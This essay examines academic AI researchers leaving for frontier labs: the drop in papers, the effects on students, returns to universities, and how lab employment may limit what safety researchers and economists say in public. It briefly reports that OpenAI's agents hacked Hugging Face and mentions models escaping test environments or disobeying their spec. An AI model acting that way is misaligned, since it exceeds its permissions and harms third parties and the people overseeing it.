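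After 2017, the increase among younger researchers was in moves to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Chikis and colleagues connect this to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published that year and which favoured companies with a lot of data and computers. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may just be Google moving into the older category.

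### Papers and patents after a move

It's hard to know what academics who joined companies would have published if they had stayed. Chikis and colleagues compared those who left between 2004 and 2018 with academics of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Academics who never change jobs are a poor comparison, because anyone who moves has to settle in and start new projects. The team excluded the year just before each move, when job hunting may disrupt people's work.

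The study estimates a number $\beta$ for each year after the move, and $e^{\beta}$ is the ratio between what the people in industry produced and what the comparison group's record would have predicted for them. Three years after the move, the ratios were

$$e^{-1.04}\approx 0.35\ \text{for papers},\qquad e^{1.84}\approx 6.3\ \text{for patents}$$

which means 65 percent fewer papers a year and 530 percent more patents. The increase in patents sounds enormous, but it started from very little. Before moving, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. If nothing else had changed, the ratios would give them about 0.74 papers and 0.38 patents, a loss of about 1.35 papers a year and a gain of about a third of a patent.

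The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the moves, so the fall in papers wasn't simply the continuation of an earlier decline. But the comparison can't rule out that people chose industry because they were tired of writing papers and might have written fewer anywhere. The academics who changed universities were already more productive before they moved, at 3.39 papers a year. The method allows for a constant difference in output, but the difference suggests that the two groups wanted different things from their careers.

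The 65 percent figure also covers only people who stayed out of universities for the year of the move and the next three years. It excludes those who returned sooner, so the average loss from all departures should be smaller.

Miserocchi and colleagues similarly compared computer scientists who joined one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, those at the companies were publishing 57 percent fewer papers a year relative to the academics. The fall was 46 percent in AI and 65 percent in the rest of computer science. Both studies found a large fall despite using different records and definitions of industry, which makes the result fairly convincing.

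From these results, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers go unwritten each year. They treat the estimate cautiously because the people who joined the six companies had been publishing more and more before they moved. If those people were writing extra papers to attract an offer, part of the later fall was a return to normal. If their output would have kept rising, the true loss is larger. The calculation also leaves out papers by whoever takes the university post instead. The figure of 1,050 is therefore a better estimate of what these people would have written than of what the public has lost.

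### Are the remaining papers better or worse?

Studies disagree about the quality of what researchers publish after they move to companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used a large public database of papers and found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) compared academics who moved with similar ones who stayed, and found that citations to the work of those who moved rose at first and then declined.

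Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that other papers cited. But they became relatively more likely to produce AI papers in the most-cited tenth, and less likely to produce such highly cited papers in other areas of computer science.

The results may be easier to reconcile than they seem. A company with a lot of computing power and a famous name can publish a few widely cited papers while keeping most of its research private. The average paper could then be less original even as the best ones become more prominent. Citations also measure attention, so a paper about a model that millions of people use will be cited often whether or not its idea is new.

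Companies also tend to hire researchers at a high point, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), the full text of Sanders and Schneier's essay in *Nature*, reports a finding from the 2025 study that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. People hired just after their best work will often look less impressive a few years later, wherever they are. Comparing them with academics who stayed helps only if those academics had just had an equally good run.

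Miserocchi and colleagues found some of the largest falls in core AI, computer vision, databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics. They also found declines in software engineering and programming languages, whose researchers develop tools for testing and verifying programs. Natural language processing, the field closest to chatbots, had the smallest fall of any area of AI. Research on the safety of language models draws on fields with large falls and fields with small ones, so it isn't obvious which figure to apply to it.

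The age of the data makes this harder still. The moves that Chikis and colleagues analysed ended in 2018 and their employment records ended in 2021, before ChatGPT. In those years Google and OpenAI published the designs of their most important language models. Labs now have more to lose by publishing, so a researcher who joins a capabilities team in 2026 may well reduce their publishing by more than 65 percent. Safety researchers may reduce theirs by less. Roger Grosse and Hoagy Cunningham both published detailed papers after joining Anthropic, and labs have reason to publish safety work because it improves their reputation and usually reveals less to competitors.

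### What happens to students

Professors' teaching is harder to measure than their output of papers. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, measured it indirectly by checking whether a university's graduates went on to found AI startups.

Of the 211 AI professors counted as departing between 2004 and 2018, 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept a university post. One departed in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. The real numbers were probably higher, because the count relied on LinkedIn profiles, which covered 71 percent of AI professors on average in a check of four universities. The professors who left were increasingly prominent. Those who left in 2018 accounted for almost 19 percent of citations to AI professors at the affected universities, up from around 5 percent for each year's departures between 2005 and 2011.

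Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 people who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI startups. For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who left each year and averaged it over three years. A university that had 28 AI professors and lost one with tenure during that time would score

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{28}+0+0\right)\approx 0.012$$

which happens to be one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between universities and years. When that much loss occurred four to six years before students graduated, their startups raised about 20 percent less early funding, or $1.66 million less for an average startup. A standard deviation more of tenured departures also went with nearly 5 percent fewer graduates founding AI startups at all.

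A 20 percent drop in funding is a lot to attribute to the loss of one professor in 28. The average university in the study had only seven AI professors, and the same formula would predict a drop of about 59 percent if one of them left, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, which depends on a fairly small number of startups and on applying the formula beyond the typical case.

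Several patterns suggest that the departures themselves caused the effect. Only the departures of tenured professors had an effect, and it was strongest for professors who worked on deep learning, the newest and most difficult technique at the time. Graduates who founded other kinds of software company weren't affected, which makes it unlikely that a general decline at the university or in its city explains the result. The departures that mattered most also took place before most of the students had enrolled, which fits because students who overlapped with a professor could still learn something from them.

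Gofman and Jin also tested whether good students had gone elsewhere, and found no drop in the number of prestigious fellowship winners among new doctoral students after professors left. The most likely explanation for the weaker startups is that equally able students arrived but learned less. However, professors were not assigned to leave at random, so an unmeasured change in a university's AI teaching could have led to both the departures and the weaker startups.

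Founding a company is an odd measure of education for anyone interested in safety. But if students need a professor to learn enough advanced machine learning to build a product, they probably also need one to learn to work out why a model misbehaves, a skill fewer people can teach.

### Losses that don't appear in the data

None of these studies follows the doctoral students of a particular professor who left. The known cases in safety research went well. Grosse's students worked with him at Anthropic, and Scott Aaronson kept his research group going. But both arrangements were unusually generous to the university, and both advisers could publish. A student whose adviser joins a secretive team may have to find another supervisor or another subject halfway through a thesis. Either may be difficult if no one else in the department works on, say, the internal workings of language models.

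Losing a professor takes years to affect the supply of researchers. A professor who supervises six doctoral students, each of whom takes six years, trains about one new researcher a year. If that professor leaves and nobody takes over, ten fewer people will have learned the subject after a decade, though the university may publish almost as many papers as before in the first year or two. Labs will eventually notice the loss because they hire people whom universities trained. Collin Burns and Ethan Perez, for example, both learned to do research as doctoral students before labs hired them. Labs that now want fewer beginners and more people with good judgement will depend even more on training done elsewhere.

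A professor's departure can also end a course on AI safety. A department will always find someone to teach introductory programming, but a safety course may exist only because one professor wanted to teach it. Some of the students who would have taken it never intended to do research but might have worked for a regulator or a hospital that uses AI.

Universities also build things that companies have little reason to build. Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre on Apertus, a language model whose data, code, parameters and development process are all public. Its developers wanted a model that industry and public administration could trust, that respected data licences and that worked in Europe's smaller languages. They didn't set out to compete with frontier labs.

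Apertus, an open model, provides the parameters and training data needed to compute influence functions, and its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, is bigger than any model in Grosse's study. An academic with enough computing time could therefore attempt a similar study without joining a lab. But a project on that scale takes many experienced engineers and researchers, the people companies most want to hire.

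### What universities get back

Some researchers who leave for industry later return to universities. Chikis and colleagues found that about 70 percent of researchers who moved to industry were still there within five years of leaving. At most around 30 percent had returned to universities, and the share may be lower because some could have moved abroad or stopped working. Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that the flow from industry back to universities was far from trivial.

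These figures may not predict what will happen to the professors who left in 2026. Most of the people in the data were young and had no permanent post waiting for them. A tenured professor on leave can easily return to their job, which should make returning more common. But Berkeley's Joey Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to choose industry, and labs pay far more than most employers in the data did. It won't be clear which matters more until the current leaves end.

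David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, spent an extended sabbatical working on alignment at Anthropic and then, like Aaronson, returned to his university. Researchers who return can tell students which problems come up when a lab tries to make a real model safer, and which published methods nobody there uses. Confidentiality agreements may prevent them from sharing the most useful details, but they can still choose better thesis topics without explaining exactly why.

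Universities can also gain when researchers don't return. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm all fund fellowships for doctoral students. Labs sometimes release code, as OpenAI did for its weak-to-strong experiments. Joint projects like Grosse's give students access to models they could never train themselves. All of these depend on a company continuing to support them. If a university loses a professor and gains access to a model, the company can withdraw that access next month, whereas the professor could have stayed for thirty years.

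### Computers, joint posts and replacements

If professors leave partly for computing power, governments and universities could provide more of it. Chikis and colleagues suggest that public computing and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. Shared computers would be particularly useful for safety research that doesn't require the latest model, such as testing a new kind of probe or finding out why a training method fails. They would do little for researchers who want to study a frontier model before its release, and they wouldn't raise academic pay.

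In *The AI brain drain*, Gofman (2021) reported that students did worse when a professor took a job in industry but kept a university post than when one left completely. He thought this was likely because a professor with two jobs has less time for students, and because a university can't hire a full-time replacement for someone who still holds the post. He also pointed out that the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep a university post, so their students had more to lose. More academics seem to be taking outside work. Chikis and colleagues, who couldn't see most consulting, found that the share of university AI researchers with a second job in industry rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021.

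The same follow-up research found that universities could avoid most of the damage by replacing a departed professor with someone of similar standing. Gofman saw no measurable effect on students' startups in those cases, but the effect was worse when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. These results come from early work on only 363 founders, and splitting so few people into groups can easily hide a real effect. Replacing a leading AI professor with an equal is also difficult when other universities are trying to do the same.

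Still, this suggests that long, open-ended leave may be the worst arrangement for students. A university could limit leave to, say, two years and use the salary it saves to hire someone to teach and supervise in the meantime. It could also make a joint post conditional on the professor continuing to supervise and on students being free to publish. These conditions would allow arrangements like Grosse's but rule out those in which the professor is listed on the university's website and does little else there.

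Sanders and Schneier say universities should stop competing on pay for stars. Universities should instead distribute salaries more equally, by raising pay for doctoral students and postdocs and limiting pay growth for the best-known professors. They argue that science is a team effort and that strong institutions outlast any individual. Raising junior researchers' pay fits the evidence well, since people under 40 leave at about six times the rate of their older colleagues. An extra $15,000 a year also matters much more to someone living on a $40,000 stipend than to someone choosing between $392,000 and $1.94 million.

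Limiting the pay of leading professors is riskier. Gofman and Jin found that the departures of tenured professors harmed students most, especially at the top ten computer science departments. Universities can't match what labs offer leading professors, but some stay because the gap is still barely tolerable, and a lower limit on their pay could lead them to leave.

Sanders and Schneier also want universities to compete on intellectual freedom. They cite research showing that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20 percent less than companies that don't. A discount of that size wouldn't close the pay gap with industry. A fifth less than $1.94 million is still about $1.55 million, four times the top university figure. Lower down the pay scale, men in industry averaged $158,000 in 2011–2021 and men at universities $93,000, so the same discount would leave a difference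 of more than $30,000. Freedom will still keep some people at universities, particularly those who want to work on problems no company would pay for.

Their proposal to reward public goods would cost less than any of this. Promotion committees mostly count papers and grants, and Sanders and Schneier want them to also give credit for maintaining open-source software and advising governments. Whether anyone else can use a safety method can depend on well-maintained code, since even AI agents did far worse at reproducing papers that came without it. At most universities, a researcher who spends six months making a method easy to run currently gets little credit for it, and a committee could change that without extra money.

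## What happens to independent judgement when safety researchers join labs?

Universities also lose critics when researchers join labs. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Sanders and Schneier name independent critique and ethical scrutiny among the academic roles that departures threaten. A professor who doesn't work for an AI company can tell a regulator that its model is unsafe without risking a salary. But people inside the company usually know far more about the model. Since late 2025, several well-known researchers have publicly debated whether that knowledge is worth the loss of independence.

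### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He joined to help write Claude's model spec, which describes how Claude should behave. He explained the move at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Although he came from a funder, most of his reasons would also apply to a professor.

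He argues that frontier companies can do some valuable things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well, such as studying alignment on the newest models, publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour and setting standards for the rest of the industry. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the good from this work currently outweighs the harm Anthropic causes by speeding up the race to build more powerful AI.

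There's good evidence that outsiders can't do some safety research. Roger Grosse, for example, needed Anthropic's models, data and computers to try influence functions on models that large. The claim that Anthropic does more good than harm is much harder to test. Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the current one, but he concedes that the comparison has to allow for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cripple its business.

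A job also gives a researcher some say in a company's decisions, though perhaps not enough. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's failed attempt to change Google's position on selling cloud services to US homeland security agencies. The dispute was about government contracts, not the safety of a model. Someone who helps write Claude's model spec has much more direct influence on that document than a DeepMind employee has on Google's cloud sales.

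Carlsmith considers the objection to his own role that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their spec. If a model ignores the rules, better rules won't help. He partly agrees, but points out that an obedient model could also do great harm if its instructions were badly written, that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear, and that a spec affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

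Some people think campaigners should stay outside the labs, because the priority should be to restrain AI development and the companies have strong reasons to resist that. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he replies that researchers still have to learn how to make AI safe in whatever time it buys, and that a lab can help the cause by publishing credible evidence of danger. He has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

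Carlsmith's essay is unusually frank about Anthropic, his new employer. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Carlsmith answers that a wiser world would stop all these companies, but that this doesn't mean Anthropic should shut down alone, or that nobody worried about safety should work there.

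### The case for leaving or staying out

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. Their chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate them in time. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

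The best reply to Bengio starts from his own admission that lab staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Even if safety researchers haven't slowed the race, they may have made the models less dangerous than they would have been. If they leave and the company carries on at the same speed, its next model could be more dangerous. So Bengio's argument holds only if their departure would slow the company down or they would do more good elsewhere. The second condition is easier to believe for researchers who don't need an unreleased model. Carlsmith would accept that test, since he says that if he left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work somewhere else.

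Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, so he has an interest in the outcome too, but his account of his own career is still useful evidence about judgement. He says he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe in the work he loved. He was a university professor at the time, which suggests that keeping researchers out of companies won't be enough to keep them honest with themselves.

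Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, who turned down the chance to work at labs, are more concerned about who will be left to govern AI. They argue that expertise, and the power that comes with it, is concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower". They cite an OpenAI figure that the company's median researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. If everyone who understands such tools works for the companies that make them, legislators will have no outside experts to consult.

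An expert who stays outside the labs may soon know less than the people they are supposed to check, so Chandar and Frazier's evidence for the labs' advantage is also a reason to join one. How much this gap in knowledge matters depends on the question. Someone judging whether an unreleased model could escape its test environment needs access to it, but a legislator who wants to know whether a bill would protect call-centre workers needs an economist or a lawyer more than someone who has used that model.

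Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that voters and politicians won't demand restraint while they can't see what is going on. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of silencing him, but he warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He therefore wants companies to report incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving and submit to independent assessments.

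An outside evaluator still depends on companies for access, which is also a problem for Gray Swan. A company that dislikes a report could cooperate less next time. Benton's proposals would help if governments made them compulsory. He also seems better placed to evaluate labs because he used to work at one, so his move is a poor argument against ever joining one.

### How a job can change what a researcher says

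An employer can affect what researchers say without telling them to lie. It can review their writing before publication, forbid them from revealing confidential information, pay them in shares and decide which questions they work on.

Carlsmith has published the terms he agreed with Anthropic, which few lab employees do. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his own work there, such as the model spec. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for Anthropic. He also keeps its communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He calls any failure of this arrangement "a strong reason to leave".

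These terms are fairly generous, but they give Carlsmith the least freedom on the subject he knows best. He needs permission to describe a disagreement over what went into Claude's spec, which only a few people could do, whereas any philosopher can write about whether AI might wipe out humanity. He also expects informal pressure, and points out that readers treat a lab employee's opinions differently, which may discourage employees from offering them.

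Bratton reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that frontier companies have also cut back on what they publish, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details of the software they use for training. This affects safety researchers who want to publish results that make sense only if readers know how the company trained the model. It may also explain part of the fall in publishing after academics join these companies.

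Shares create a more direct conflict. Suppose a researcher with $2 million of a company's shares is deciding whether to advise against releasing a model. A delay that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost the researcher $100,000. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity when he might have to judge whether Claude was safe.

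An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly influenced them, and that friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider were more likely to bias their thinking. Another reader objected that not noticing a bias isn't good evidence of not having one. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the social pressures, which refusing shares wouldn't remove. Someone else suggested that colleagues might take a warning more seriously from a person who also stands to lose money by it.

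Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now. He acknowledged the conflict of interest, but gave weight to what the money could do for charity and for his own freedom, security and family. He raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay level with everyone else's. He argued that paying them less could push researchers with only a moderate interest in safety towards work on making models more capable.

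Researchers may start adjusting what they say before a lab has hired them. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash argues that people who want to work on AI safety expect that labs won't hire them if they become known for criticising the labs. Academics who keep quiet for this reason do so without anyone reviewing their papers, and nobody can count the criticisms they withhold.

### What the documented disputes establish

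Suppression means a company blocks a statement or punishes someone for making it. An incentive gives people a reason to stay quiet of their own accord. Both can keep the public ignorant, but they require different evidence and remedies.

Anthropic's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements is the clearest restriction on record. These agreements forbade people to criticise the company, and because they were secret, readers couldn't know why a former employee had nothing bad to say. Carlsmith reports that Anthropic has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. He thinks they were bad and that an Anthropic co-founder's public comment about them was misleading, though the co-founder later clarified it. The agreements prove that the company restricted speech, but not whether anyone withheld a serious safety concern as a result.

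The most serious dispute of 2026 is at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports the company's explanation that they had broken its rules for handling such information. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI suspected them of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

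NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired employees say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also feared the company might go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies all of this. It says the three committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it didn't dismiss them for raising concerns.

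Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern, and a company can enforce a rule strictly against people it finds troublesome. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know exactly what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by others. Without that information, an outsider can't conclude that the firings were suppression.

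The firings could still make other staff more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a letter in which the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They sent it to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who also works for one of the company's suppliers. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees who aren't sure which conversations with outsiders the rules allow may avoid them all. That would be particularly damaging for safety research, where people at different companies and universities often work on the same problem.

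However, many lab employees do speak up. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, important staff members still at the company publicly agreed with him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

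This is strong evidence against the idea that labs forbid all criticism. But it's safer for an employee to say that the whole industry is reckless than to say that a colleague's test was badly designed, or that their own company released a model too soon. A warning about the whole industry blames nobody in particular and may even agree with what the chief executive says in speeches. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" in a discussion titled *Safety researchers should take public stance*, but also thought people at labs were "cagier" than they should be.

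### Economists whose readers make policy

The same concern applies, perhaps more strongly, to the economists Google and Anthropic hired in 2026, because legislators who read a study of AI and jobs often can't check it themselves. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she was confident the new recruits would push the companies to share more data. She added that the public would lose out if they couldn't speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have people's trust.

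Brad Carson, a former university president, has made the most direct allegation of suppression. He says former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or ask them for a reply. Carson has no obvious reason to invent it, since he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, but his account is second-hand.

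The companies say their research helps the public. A Google spokesperson told Tiku that society needs more data so that decision-makers can respond to what is really happening. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that the company's research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, argues that publishing quickly lets policymakers act while they still have time.

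Even if all of these are true, the research could still leave out what matters most. In July, Google reported that AI was helping workers and not replacing them, and several news organisations repeated the conclusion in their headlines. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time before leaving in May, explained why the kind of data AI companies share can miss job losses. A record of a worker's chats with an AI model won't show that the employer is about to replace that worker with an agent. To find out, a researcher would have to watch the employer redesign its work.

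Mishkin also thinks that the companies can be too interested in a future where AI automates everyone's job, and pay too little attention to AI making existing jobs worse. This can happen without anyone censoring a paper, because the economists answer the questions that are easy to study with the company's data.

Some favourable findings may also reflect views that researchers held before they joined a lab. Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alexander Imas had all published work on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI before they joined, so writing more of it now wouldn't prove that they had changed their minds. The companies may have chosen them partly because of their existing views, which would tilt the debate even if no economist's opinion changed.

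Economists and other scholars who stay at universities also face some of this pressure. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that most people on the floor where he used to work at MIT had some idea of a future job at Anthropic. He has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept AI lab money through a third party because federal science funding has become so uncertain. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing more of her professors to the labs. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) includes a possible stock market listing among the attractions, which would give a professor a personal stake in the company's reputation.

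### Terms that might protect independence

A written right to publish is the most obvious protection, and Carlsmith's agreement is an example. However, he negotiated it as a well-known writer before he accepted the job, so it is weak evidence of what a new graduate could get. His harsh essay about Anthropic is encouraging, although he wrote it before he started and showed it to the company's communications staff. A harder test would be for him to publish a serious criticism of the model spec when Anthropic would have preferred to keep that criticism private.

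For research meant for policymakers, a lab could let its economists publicly register each study's question before they see the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Anyone could then ask what had happened to a study that never appeared. The company could still choose questions that suit it, but it would be harder to withhold unfavorable results.

Some employees disclose that they hold equity, as Carlsmith did, and some limit what they can gain from it. In the discussion of his essay, one Anthropic employee reported having made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, with the company adding to the donation. This reduces the personal gain from a high share price, but someone who cares a lot about the charity will still want the price to rise. Selling the shares, or never accepting them, would remove more of the conflict. There is no good evidence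 yet that disclosure or a pledge changes the advice safety staff give.

University leave is already common, and it should protect independence by giving professors somewhere to go after an argument with the company. Scott Aaronson's case is encouraging because, once back in Texas, he talked openly about why OpenAI hadn't released his watermark. But leave works this way only for someone who expects to return, and Joey Gonzalez predicted, according to 张, that most of his colleagues on leave won't return. A professor who hopes to turn a two-year leave into a permanent job has good reason to avoid annoying the company near the end.

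A fixed end date that neither side can extend would reduce that temptation. The university could also ask that any shares be paid out in cash when the leave ends, so the professor doesn't return with a large investment in a company they might teach about, write about or advise the government on.

Limits on reviewing one's own employer are the easiest of these terms to check, because other people can see whether someone left the room. Paul Christiano's promise to recuse himself at the OpenAI Foundation is one such limit. Anthropic's description of Jones as an independent expert on the Federal Reserve's task force is weaker than a rule that he must step aside when the task force discusses Anthropic. Evaluators need a similar rule for former lab staff. If a researcher moves from a lab to an organisation like METR and keeps shares in the lab, someone else should assess the lab's models until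 the researcher no longer holds the shares.
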